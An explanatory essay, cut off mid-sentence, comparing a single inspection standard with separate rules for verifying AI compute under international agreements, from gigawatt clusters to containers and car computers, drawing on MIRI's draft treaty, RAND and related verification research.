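# One inspection standard or several for large AI clusters and dispersed AI hardware

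## What an inspection rule for AI compute consists of

AI compute means the specialised chips, and the machines built from them, that developers use to train and run AI models. Since about 2023, researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit or oversee the most advanced AI by controlling this hardware. Such an agreement does little unless the parties can tell whether the others are keeping it. Most proposals therefore include inspection, through visits, instruments or cryptographic reports, to establish how much hardware exists and what its owners do with it. The hardware ranges from campuses that can draw more electricity than San Diego uses on average to the computer in a car. The proposals differ on whether one set of inspection rules should cover all of it, often without giving reasons.

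### Why inspect the hardware

Training a model takes data, code and compute. Data and code are hard to inspect because anyone who holds them can copy them and carry them across a border unseen. Chips are harder to hide and cannot be copied. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board that gives the views of the board's scientists and not those of the UN, lists five properties that make compute suitable for inspection. Compute is necessary, and the amount used in frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It is detectable, because large-scale development needs large installations. It is excludable, meaning that a state can withhold it, unlike a published algorithm. It is also quantifiable, and its production is concentrated, with a single company, TSMC, making about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. *Verifying International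 Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation RAND, adds that inspectors could also meter electricity, but it has so many other uses that accounting for it would intrude on many people who have nothing to do with AI.

The argument from detectability applies to large installations. Once on site, an inspector can count the chips in a private server room as easily as those on a gigawatt campus, but the server room is much harder to find.

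### Six kinds of deployment

A cluster is a set of AI chips connected so that they can work on one task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, compares clusters made of different chips by converting their capacity into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which peaks at 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision. The largest single site by this measure is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch projected in June 2026 that it would reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, and a report listed in Epoch's *AI data centers* still described it in November as the world's largest.

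Several data centres can also train one model under one coordinating organisation, which Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call distributed training in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. Microsoft designed its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta for this, and GeekWire reports that they are roughly 700 miles apart. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". Epoch put the Wisconsin site at about 450,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026 and expected Atlanta to reach 740,000 in June, which would put the two together slightly above Colossus 2.

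How common it is to train a model across several sites depends on what counts as a separate site. Epoch calls clusters of several campuses uncommon and says that developers have demonstrated them only below frontier scale. Kryś and colleagues list GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained across several data centres, but note that the distances between the data centres are not public. Both statements can be true if they were close together. Meta's Prometheus in Ohio is an intermediate case. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* describes it as one cluster whose network joins hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings, and says Meta has already trained models on it. A "per site" rule would need to specify whether Prometheus is one site or several.

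The remaining kinds are much smaller or much more scattered. One example of a small server room is a university cluster of about 0.5 megawatts (MW), which Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) mention in *How to Catch a GPU*. At their rate of roughly one kilowatt per H100, it would hold about 500 H100-equivalents. Volunteers can pool hardware over the internet and train a model with no central owner, which Kryś and colleagues call decentralised training. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters. To indicate how many machines volunteers might assemble, they cite Folding@home, which had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak, though they warn that its workload was very different from AI training. A containerised data centre is a complete small data centre in a transportable box. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that one commercial product, the Vertiv SmartMod, fits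 about 100 H100-equivalents into a 12-metre container. An edge device is a machine outside any data centre that runs an AI model itself. One example is the driving computer that Tesla introduced in 2019, which performs 144 trillion operations per second by the company's figure, about 7 per cent of the capacity of one H100 and roughly one fifteen-millionth of that of Colossus 2.

### The four parts of a rule

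An inspection rule for any of this hardware must specify what is forbidden, which hardware its owner must declare, how inspectors check compliance, and how often and how thoroughly they do so.

An agreement can forbid an activity or the possession of hardware. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, separating unauthorised training from unauthorised data centres. Drafters usually state training limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps in a training run, and hardware limits in FLOP per second. Among the proposals with numerical limits that Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate, ceilings on a single training run range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two proposals also cap the speed of a cluster, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second. On Epoch's 8-bit measure, those caps correspond to about 5,000 and 50,000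 H100-equivalents. At 16-bit precision an H100 is half as fast, so the same caps correspond to twice as many chips. A treaty that didn't specify the precision would therefore leave its hardware limit uncertain by a factor of two.

A simple product connects the two kinds of limit:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of a chip × share of the peak achieved × time

If H100s run at 40 per cent of a 16-bit peak of about 10^15 operations per second, ten thousand of them perform 10^25 operations in about 29 days, and one thousand take about nine and a half months. The size of the smallest cluster that can break a ban on large training runs therefore depends on how long it can run before someone inspects it.

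The declaration trigger is the size threshold or other property that requires an owner to report hardware to the inspecting body. The proposals differ even more on this point. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), begins monitoring at 16 H100s, whereas Baker and colleagues consider only clusters of thousands of high-end chips and think a threshold of hundreds of thousands may be practical. They exclude smaller clusters because checking them would mean inspecting modest installations and even consumer hardware, and would require more precise methods. They concede that this exclusion could miss dangerous uses, since it is not clear that a frontier model must run at scale to be dangerous.

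A trigger also needs a unit of measurement, and the choice can change how sites rank. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2 second, at about 946 MW, though the margin of error is wide enough that this order is uncertain. By computing capacity, Colossus 2 ranks ahead of New Carlisle. The rule must also specify which hardware or work to count together. If the trigger applies to each building, or to each customer of a cloud provider, an owner can split hardware or work into parts that each fall below it, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. Baker and colleagues add chips together wherever they are, provided that a single entity controls them. This covers an owner who scatters chips over twenty towns, but it may not cover volunteers, whose hardware has no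 single controller and who might each own only a few chips.

Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods of checking, in three groups. A state can use some without anyone's permission, such as satellite imagery, energy monitoring and customs data. Others are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, which require access. The last two need special features in the chips, which would report their location or their use automatically. Remote attestation, a cryptographic proof sent over a network of what software a piece of hardware is running, belongs with this last group. The methods establish different facts. For example, an inspector who visits a data centre can count the chips, but Wasil and colleagues note that a visit will probably not reveal unauthorised training unless the chips also log their activity.

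An inspection rule must also set how often inspectors visit and how thoroughly they check. In the arithmetic above, ten thousand H100s needed a month to pass 10^25 FLOP, so an annual visit could come eleven months late. Challenge inspections, which are made at short notice, shorten the delay, but only for sites already under suspicion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a four-level scale of assurance by Brundage and colleagues. The highest level combines short-notice visits with destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, and Brundage and colleagues consider it not yet feasible. Ordinary physical inspection is feasible now, but it is labour-intensive and doesn't provide a continuous view. Method and frequency also depend on each other. Baker and colleagues point out that if a chip's security features only reveal tampering rather than prevent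 it, someone has to inspect a random sample in person.

A regime can be uniform in some of these parts and varied in others. States might forbid the same training runs and apply the same declaration trigger everywhere, but station inspectors permanently at Colossus 2 and rely on attestations and occasional visits for a university with 500 chips. Calling such a regime "one standard" or "several" is misleading unless one specifies which part is meant.

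### The two errors, and coverage

Inspectors can miss a violation or accuse a party that has kept the rules. Detection probability, the chance that they find a violation within a stated period, covers only missed violations. Repeating a check raises this probability. If a monthly check has a 20 per cent chance of finding a given violation, and the checks are independent, the chance of finding it within a year is 1 − 0.8^12, or about 93 per cent. But repetition also makes false alarms more likely. If each check has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an honest site, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11 per cent.

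The number of sites matters in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If checks wrongly flagged one honest site in a hundred, a single round would flag about 3 to 13 honest sites in the larger class, and 100 to 300 if the smaller sites were included. The error rate would probably be higher at small sites, because many methods rely on sampling and approximation, which Baker and colleagues expect to have trouble distinguishing small violations from statistical noise. An alarm need not become an accusation, and Baker and colleagues suggest responding first with a request for clarification, then with focused investigations, more intrusive checks and temporary pauses. Each step takes time, however, so handling 300 alarms would take much more work than handling three.

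Coverage is the share of relevant compute to which the rules and checks apply. No regime exists yet, so there is no figure to report, but outside estimates show how much coverage depends on what is counted. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Finding the buildings is harder. Epoch's database of sites covered an estimated 26 per cent of global AI computing capacity in March 2026 and 44 per cent, at 86 sites, in September. A small number of sites can therefore account for a large share of the compute, which favours a high trigger. However, a violator can choose to operate where the rules and checks don't apply. A regime that covered 90 per cent of 20.2 million H100-equivalents would leave two million outside it, nearly twice the capacity of Colossus 2.

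### Known clusters and unknown ones

Baker and colleagues break verification into four subgoals. The inspecting body must verify that owners described their use of compute accurately (1A) and that the declared use complies with the rules (1B). It must also account for all large-scale use of known clusters, so that nobody runs a secret job on declared machines (2A), and establish that no other large clusters exist (2B). A violator will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so the weakest subgoal sets the detection probability of the whole regime. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation, since a violator could also combine a little unaccounted time on declared machines with a little hidden hardware. To allow for that, they suggest setting the threshold for each subgoal at, say, half the overall limit.

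The difference between 2A and 2B matters for small and scattered hardware because a tool that works well for one may not help with the other. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method in which the inspecting body places a device on the link between a data centre and the outside world. The device captures all traffic and records a timestamped hash (a short digital fingerprint) of it. On request, the owner must show that the declared workloads match those fingerprints. The method serves subgoals 1A and 2A at the level of a whole cluster, without any device inside the servers. It assumes that the inspectors know where the cluster is, and the paper explicitly excludes 2B.

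The declaration trigger also determines how much work 2B involves. For the purpose of a violation, a site is undeclared only if its owner should have reported it and did not. If the trigger is 10,000 chips, a container with 100 chips and no connection to a larger system falls outside the rule, and its owner does not have to report it. If the trigger is lowered to 16 chips, the owner must report the container, and someone has to check it if it is declared or find it if it is not.

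### The law as of December 2026

The compute thresholds now in force apply to models and their developers. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must in principle notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents, and it places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Both thresholds refer to the compute used to train a model, so owning a million chips does not by itself trigger these duties.

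Neither law prescribes physical inspection of compute, and no other law in force appears to require routine inspection of AI clusters. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, but this only examines software. Export controls come closer to physical inspection. Wasil and colleagues cite the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, whose officials check defence exports before and after shipment, as a precedent for tracking AI chips. The Commerce Department makes similar checks on the goods it licenses, including advanced chips. These checks cover who holds an exported item and for what purpose, but they are not a system for accounting for a cluster's work.

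The United States briefly had a reporting rule for clusters themselves. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second (about 50,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch's measure), including its location and total computing power. The order's initial definition counted only machines in a single data centre connected by a fast network, so an owner with 100,000 H100s spread evenly over three cities would have had no cluster to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

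## The case for one standard for every cluster

A single standard for every cluster would close the gap that Executive Order 14110 left for scattered chips. It would count only the combined capacity of the chips, regardless of their building, owner or purpose. The fullest example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. They believe that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like present methods. Their draft would therefore halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, which is why its limits are so low. A milder agreement could keep the same structure and set higher limits.

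### Thresholds, trigger and tests

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval and monitoring, while smaller runs need neither. It also bans further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. The 10^24 FLOP limit is below the 2025 state of the art, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

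A cluster must be declared if it has more than 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues measure speed at 16-bit precision, at which one H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second, so the threshold is about 15.8 PFLOP/s (quadrillion operations per second).

Chips belong to the same cluster if they meet any one of three tests. The first is physical co-location, which covers three eight-chip servers in the same building even if no cable joins them. The second is a total bandwidth between machines of more than 25 gigabits per second, a figure chosen because it exceeds almost any internet connection outside a data centre. The third is that the chips are networked "to perform workloads together", at any speed or distance, so an owner who joined chips in three cities for one job would have to declare them as a cluster.

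None of the tests mentions ownership. If two firms each kept ten H100s in the same building, the chips would appear to form one cluster of 20, and the definition does not specify which firm would have to declare it.

Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100s partly by calculating training times. At 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. An undeclared cluster of that size could therefore complete a training run large enough to require monitoring, but would be impractically slow for a banned run. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Other proposals set higher thresholds. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, begins licensing at 10^17 operations per second and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*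 at 10^18, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

Any cluster above the threshold must be in a facility that the state has declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspecting organisation. States must register the location, type and number of the chips, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Large data centres can usually stay where they are and remain privately owned. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents must move into larger monitored facilities, where their owners can keep using them remotely.

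### Why a limit on speed was not enough

The original definition measured clusters only by speed. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced a second limit. A cluster now also requires registration if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of high-bandwidth memory in total. This is the fast memory attached to an AI chip, and 16 H100s have 1,280 GB of it.

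The original text already prohibited joint training on scattered hardware, because such hardware meets the last of the three tests, but violations were hard to prove. An evader could spread thousands of chips over many sites, each below the threshold, and if inspectors found one site, its operator could deny any connection with the others. Whether a site belongs to a larger network depends on what its chips do and where they send the results, and one visit may not reveal either. An inspector can, however, determine how much memory a site has by examining its hardware.

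In the simplest methods of training over the internet, each site holds a copy of the whole model, so the site's memory limits the model's size. Chips differ widely in how much memory they have for a given speed. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives the example of 50 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Together they run at 15.6 PFLOP/s, just under the speed limit, but they have 4,000 GB of memory, more than three times as much as 16 H100s. Under the new limit, an owner could keep at most 16 A100s unregistered, with a combined speed of about 5 PFLOP/s.

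MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and multiplies the number of sites by five. These estimates are approximate because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried. They also don't fully support MIRI's claim that the limit closes the loophole, since a wealthy state could pay double. The additional sites may be the greater obstacle, because each one needs technicians to install and maintain it, and any technician might report the operation.

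### Full inspection at a large site

Under the draft's assumptions, a site with 100,000 H100s performs 10^24 operations in less than three hours. Occasional visits can't enforce a ban on training runs there, so the draft provides for continuous on-site verification. It leaves the choice of methods to the technical body, but its list of options and the related technical proposals suggest a sequence.

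Inspectors would begin by counting the chips and comparing them with the register. They could observe every transfer, and would treat a broken chip as working until the technical body certified its destruction.

Resident inspectors would then control what the operator may train. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, the operator must provide the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing after checking that it uses only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body can request copies of the partly trained model and order a pause.

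Inspectors can check an operator's reports by using cameras to monitor the hardware and instruments to measure its power use, heat and network traffic. They can tell from a power meter that chips are running when they should be off, but not much about what the chips are computing. Inspectors could also restrict the work itself by requiring slow cables wherever an operator has permission only to run models, because training a model with 2025 methods needs much more bandwidth between chips than running a finished one.

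Recording the traffic gives inspectors evidence to examine later. The hashing device proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* is also a gateway that removes hidden messages. An operator could encode messages in the exact timing of data packets or in arbitrary numbers in their headers, so the gateway re-times the packets and replaces those numbers with random ones that the two sides generate jointly. The inspecting body receives only the hashes, and an optical splitter gives the operator a copy of the outgoing signal to confirm that nothing else is sent. With this design, neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls.

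Inspectors need to check only a random sample of the hashes against the operator's stored data. If the operator has misreported a fraction p of the records, the chance that k random choices include at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, inspectors who choose 3,200 to check have a 96 per cent chance of detecting it, regardless of how much traffic the site handles. The gateway makes it hard to get a secret job's results out, but only if physical monitoring ensures that they have no other exit, and it doesn't prevent the job from running.

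A matching hash shows that the operator has not altered a record since the gateway captured it, but it does not show that the declared computation produced the record. To check that, inspectors would re-run a sample of the declared work and compare the results with the records. Exact comparison is difficult because the same AI computation can give slightly different outputs each time. The data may also include trade or state secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), propose installing single-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building a neutral data centre that both sides have verified, which could process confidential data without revealing them. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after about five years of serious effort.

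Until then, where the available methods cannot provide enough assurance, the draft takes a cruder approach and requires the operator to switch the chips off and inspectors to verify that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as reliable even if all other methods leave doubt, because someone can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

### The same steps in a room with 20 chips

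Twenty H100s are four more than the threshold of 16. On the draft's assumptions, they would pass 10^22 FLOP in about six days but would need 585 days to reach 10^24 FLOP.

The chips are easy to count. Resident inspectors are harder to justify, because a run that broke the main ban would take about 19 months on this cluster. Quarterly visits would give inspectors six opportunities to discover such a run before it finished, provided that the chips logged their computations. Those visits would be less effective at enforcing the rule on medium-sized runs, because the operator could start and finish an unapproved run of 10^22 FLOP between visits.

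A power meter works on a cluster of any size. Slow cables are less useful for small clusters, because they restrict only the traffic between servers. Twenty H100s would fit into three eight-chip servers, and the chips inside each server would still have fast connections to one another.

A treaty that required "the same standard" for sampling traffic at large and small sites would have to specify whether it meant the same percentage of false records or the same amount of hidden work. For a given chance of detection, the number of samples needed depends only on the share of records that are false, so finding misreporting of 0.1 per cent takes 3,200 samples both in a room with 20 chips and on a campus with 100,000. But if false records are proportional to hidden work, 0.1 per cent represents the work of 100 chips on the campus and a fiftieth of one chip in the room. Inspectors who cared about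 the absolute amount of hidden work could therefore use a coarser test in the room. Thirty samples would give them a 96 per cent chance of detecting misreporting of 10 per cent, which is the work of two chips. They would need about 160,000 samples to have the same chance of detecting that amount on the campus.

The gateway also needs a secure perimeter. A campus with guards and cameras may already have one, but someone could carry the results out of a university server room on a disk.

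Re-running declared work is better suited to small sites, because much of the equipment would be off-site and many sites could share it. Harack and colleagues intend their proposals to cover small data centres as well as large ones. They assume, pessimistically, that developers will be able to train large models across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspecting only large data centres would not be enough.

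The draft directs the technical body to vary its checks according to how likely a site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. A data centre that previously trained frontier models might receive closer monitoring, while a military one might have more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. Every cluster above the threshold is still subject to the same ban, the same trigger and the same duty to accept continuous verification. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states might consider the differences in checks unfair, which could weaken support for the agreement.

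### Arguments for a single line

If a single threshold depends only on capacity, owners cannot escape it by reclassifying their hardware or changing the building. If containers had lighter rules than data centres, an owner could avoid the stricter rules by filling a field with containers. The draft also forbids states from splitting a cluster to bring its parts below the threshold, or rotating chips between sites to defeat monitoring.

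Even so, the draft contains some categories, since the technical body can grant exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, including for training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer might therefore try to present a general-purpose model as medical software, although the run would still be supervised. Evaders can also exploit the line itself, which MIRI had to amend within five months. A single standard reduces the number of such boundaries but cannot eliminate them.

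Another reason to prefer a single standard is that it treats states equally. The same threshold applies to a country with one enormous campus and a country with hundreds of small sites, and no government has to accept that its hardware is classed as more suspect. The effects would still be unequal. A country whose clusters all had fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to relocate every cluster above the threshold, while the largest American and Chinese campuses could stay where they are. The draft also gives states unequal authority. The United States and China are the only initial members of its Executive Council, each can veto the technical body's decisions, and only their inspectors approve training runs.

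A single text would also be easier to learn. Operators, customs officials and national legislators could all work from one definition, and inspectors would not need a separate manual for containers. But to apply the definition, the operator of a small cluster must know the speed and memory of each chip, the total bandwidth between machines and, because of the co-location test, what other chips are in the building.

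Koopmanschap and Barten make a more fundamental argument, that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control. If 20 chips can break a ban, it doesn't matter whether they are in a laboratory or a container. They also argue that lowering the threshold doesn't by itself make known chips harder to control, because each chip is monitored individually. It does make enforcement more expensive, because more owners could commit a violation, and it makes undeclared sites harder to find. They expect the detection of those sites to be the first part of the system to fail.

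The principle supports uniform coverage more clearly than uniform inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten accept any form of control that detects and stops violations, so a state could satisfy them with inspectors at one site and automatic reports from another. The principle also doesn't lead directly to a limit per cluster. If someone can break the ban by combining many small sites, none of which has enough capacity alone, the principle applied strictly would require control of every one of them, however small. The draft partly meets this requirement by tracking new AI chips from the factory until they reach a declared facility, but it allows existing chips below the limit to remain unmonitored.

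### Eight new chips against a fixed line

As chips improve, it takes fewer of them to reach a limit defined by capacity. For example, Rahman lists a rack of 72 chips from Nvidia's GB200 generation, which followed the H100, at 162 PFLOP/s and 13,824 GB, or 2.25 PFLOP/s and 192 GB per chip. The table compares several sets of chips with the two limits, 1,280 GB and about 15.8 PFLOP/s. The second limit is 15.84 PFLOP/s in the original text and 15.824 in the current one because they round the speed of an H100 differently.

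| Chips | Speed (PFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Covered by the original text | Covered since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100 | 7.9 | 640 | No | No |
| 16 H100 | 15.8 | 1,280 | No | No |
| 50 A100 | 15.6 | 4,000 | No | Yes |
| 6 of the GB200 generation | 13.5 | 1,152 | No | No |
| 7 of the GB200 generation | 15.75 | 1,344 | No | Yes |
| 8 of the GB200 generation | 18.0 | 1,536 | Yes | Yes |

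Eight of the new chips exceed the speed limit by 14 per cent and the memory limit by 20 per cent, so a single server containing them would need registration. As a cluster of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents, it would also have to move to a monitored facility. The same would be true of a server with eight of any chip that has more than 160 GB of memory or a speed of about 1.98 PFLOP/s or more. Seven of the new chips stay just within the speed limit but exceed the memory limit, so the largest unregistered set is six.

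By the draft's own reasoning, the server should be above the limit. Its 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit speed, and at half of that peak it would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 640 days, sooner than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues wanted a limit that ordinary people would not cross by accident, and $500,000 worth of H100s, filling two servers, met that condition. With the newer chips, a laboratory or small company could cross the limit by buying one machine.

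### Consolidation and revision

Defenders of a single standard can reply that inspectors would not have to visit all these small owners if the chips were moved to large facilities. One facility with 10,000 chips can replace 500 rooms with 20 each, and every inspection then takes place at a site large enough to justify the equipment. Scher and colleagues do not consider the move an excessive burden, because customers of cloud providers already use chips located elsewhere. Moving the chips works for an owner who only needs the results of a computation, but not for hardware that must be where it is used, such as the computer in a vehicle.

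Consolidation also takes time. The draft requires states to locate and consolidate every covered cluster within 120 days, but its appendix sets a slower schedule for monitoring them. Monitoring starts on day 1 for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 for those above 1,000, by day 100 for those above 100, and within two years for the rest. These deadlines roughly match the time the smallest cluster in each group would need to perform 10^24 operations: 1.2 days, 11.7 days, 117 days and two years. The deadlines differ by cluster size but serve the same objective, which is to start monitoring a cluster before it can complete a banned run.

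However, the schedule achieves this only for the smallest clusters in each group. A cluster of 5,000 H100s could complete a banned run in little more than two days but might not be monitored until day 10. The authorities would know about honest owners from day 1, when all owners must report their clusters, but a dishonest owner could finish a banned run before inspectors arrived.

The other reply is that the parties can revise the thresholds. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, which requires both the United States and China to agree. Scher and colleagues anticipate that the threshold might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents. The largest set of GB200-generation chips that could go unregistered would then shrink from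 six to three.

The line might have to fall further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If the line fell at the same rate, it would drop from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and below two after two years, and after three years a single H100 would exceed it. They doubt that monitoring consumer computers would be feasible and consider it morally undesirable. To prevent the line from falling that far, they would ban research into more efficient algorithms and chips, so their single standard depends on a much more controversial restriction. Raising the line would spare the owner of one new server but make unregistered clusters more dangerous. A cluster of 32 H100-equivalents could complete a banned run in one year, while a cluster of 16 would need two.

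## The case for separate rules for small, mobile and edge hardware

A limit on training runs matters little for a machine too slow to reach it. On the draft treaty's assumptions, the driving computer that Tesla introduced in 2019 would need about 440 years to perform 10^24 operations. The danger from a car's computer depends on which model it runs and what the car allows that model to do. Checking every car for banned training runs would not show whether each was running the model its maker had declared.

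The main argument for separate rules is that inspectors need to establish the scale and kind of computation at a training cluster, whereas on an edge device they need to identify the model and the limits on its actions. Harack and colleagues' work supplies most of the technical material for a separate rulebook for each kind of hardware, though they don't propose one.

### Data centres and weapons

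Harack and colleagues expect rules on data-centre computation to become verifiable after about five years of serious effort, but they rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "Very limited" today and only "Limited" after the same effort. Rules on weapons are slightly more verifiable today than rules on data centres, presumably because inspectors could already establish some simple facts about a device, such as how much computing power it carries.

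Data centres are easier to verify than small, mobile and edge hardware because both sides can install equipment there that records the work and later proves what it was. This equipment is needed because an inspector standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without tools, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes in its summary of the research. Some tools already exist on a limited scale for less sensitive work. Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, supports confidential computing, which protects data while the chip is using it and can prove which code ran.

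The obstacle to inspecting weapons is more political than technical. Almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an adversary counter it, so states may refuse an inspection even if it would work. This concern is weaker for a delivery robot or a car. Harack and colleagues chose weapons because they are the hardest case, and say they have probably missed approaches that would be reasonable for civilian devices, so their low rating is weak evidence about civilian hardware.

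Rules on how a model is used are also hard to enforce by measuring computation, in data centres as well as on devices. A security specialist and a criminal might ask a model the same question about a weakness in a network, and the computation would be identical. To tell them apart, an inspector would need to know who was asking and why, not just how many operations the hardware performed.

### Choosing the enclosure

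An enclosure is a physical boundary that inspectors verify and then monitor. They can treat everything inside it as one unit and concentrate on what goes in and out. Harack and colleagues discuss enclosures of four sizes: the chip, the pod, the container and the building.

An enclosure around a single chip suits a model small enough to run on that chip. A large model is spread across many chips, so a mechanism inside one of them might not have access to enough of the model to apply a rule about it.

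A pod is a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together, such as Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Because a pod can carry out a whole training step or produce a whole answer, a gateway machine at its edge can record complete operations. Repairs are the main drawback. AI chips often fail, and an inspector might have to watch every replacement to make sure nobody alters anything else.

When inspection covers a whole building, resident inspectors can supervise repairs, and the gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* records traffic at the building level. But the owner must accept foreign inspectors on the premises and disclose the building's location.

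Any of these enclosures can contain older chips that have no security features, because the checking equipment sits outside the chips. States could also use several enclosures at once, so that a false report about a pod would conflict with the building's records. But no single size suits all hardware, since requiring resident inspectors everywhere would make no sense for a car, and relying on single chips would miss much of what a cluster does.

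### Containers at undisclosed places

Armed forces have a reason to hide their computers, because an enemy can attack a data centre if it knows the location. Harack and colleagues suggest that a containerised data centre could reconcile secrecy with inspection, although they call the idea highly speculative.

Engineers from both sides would examine the hardware in a shared facility and install sensors to detect tampering. They would then close it inside an ordinary shipping container, which the owner could move anywhere. The container would continuously report on the hardware's work and the condition of the enclosure. The owner would run the network that carried these reports and could use it to disguise their origin. If the reports stopped for more than an agreed number of seconds, the owner would have to bring the container back for inspection.

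Harack and colleagues don't specify how many seconds a container may go silent. The limit has to be short because someone could open the container and alter the hardware in an hour. If the only concern were a banned training run, an hour's silence would hardly matter, since a container with 100 H100-equivalents would need 117 days to perform 10^24 operations.

It is unclear whether inspectors could trust reports from a container they could no longer find. They would depend on the cryptographic keys inside it, and an owner who extracted those keys could send false reports. Separate keys for the chips, network switches and enclosure would make this harder, since the owner would have to extract all of them without triggering an alarm.

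The owner would also have reason to distrust the arrangement, because the inspecting state could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and note exactly when each container's sensors registered it. A few such events in different places would reveal the containers' locations. Shielding and less precise sensors would reduce this risk, but less precise sensors might also detect less tampering. Repairs would be inconvenient, because the owner would have to either return the container to the facility or install spare capacity at the start and leave broken chips in place.

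Keeping positions secret would also make illegal containers harder to recognise. Suppose a satellite photographed a container with unusually large cooling equipment. If every inspected container had a declared position, a container found anywhere else would be suspicious. If positions were secret, the owner could claim that it was an inspected container, and could prove this only by revealing its position. Negotiators have faced a similar problem with mobile missiles.

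One compromise would restrict containers to running finished models and confine training to large data centres at known locations. A state that left the agreement would then expose its training sites to attack but keep many of its mobile computers. Harack and colleagues think this would make a first strike less attractive. The compromise would satisfy both sides only if they believed that training new models, rather than using existing ones, shifted power between them.

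Harack and colleagues make one explicit suggestion of separate rules, which is that civilian and military chips may need different tracking systems. Location checks precise enough to tell apart the closely packed data centres of Northern Virginia might be intolerable to armed forces for reasons of secrecy.

### Binding a device to an approved model

Harack and colleagues divide the life of an AI-enabled device into three stages. Developers build and test the model, someone installs it, and the device then uses it. The rules for data centres can cover the first stage, but installation and use need rules of their own.

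The simplest rules limit what the model can control. For example, the owner of a weapon might show that its AI has no access to the firing mechanism. To check this, an inspector would have to study the design and examine devices of that type, which would probably disclose unrelated secrets. The owner could also evade the rule by having a remote computer send the command to fire, though only while the weapon remained in contact with that computer.

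The owner could instead show that the device has too little processing power, memory, internal bandwidth or electricity to operate fully autonomously. This is a capacity limit, like the one for clusters, but it would have to be set for each type of device, based on what it does.

A more detailed rule would require the device to run an approved model. Inspectors would then face what Harack and colleagues call the software update problem, which is that an owner can pass an inspection and install a different model afterwards. Their least speculative solution has four steps:

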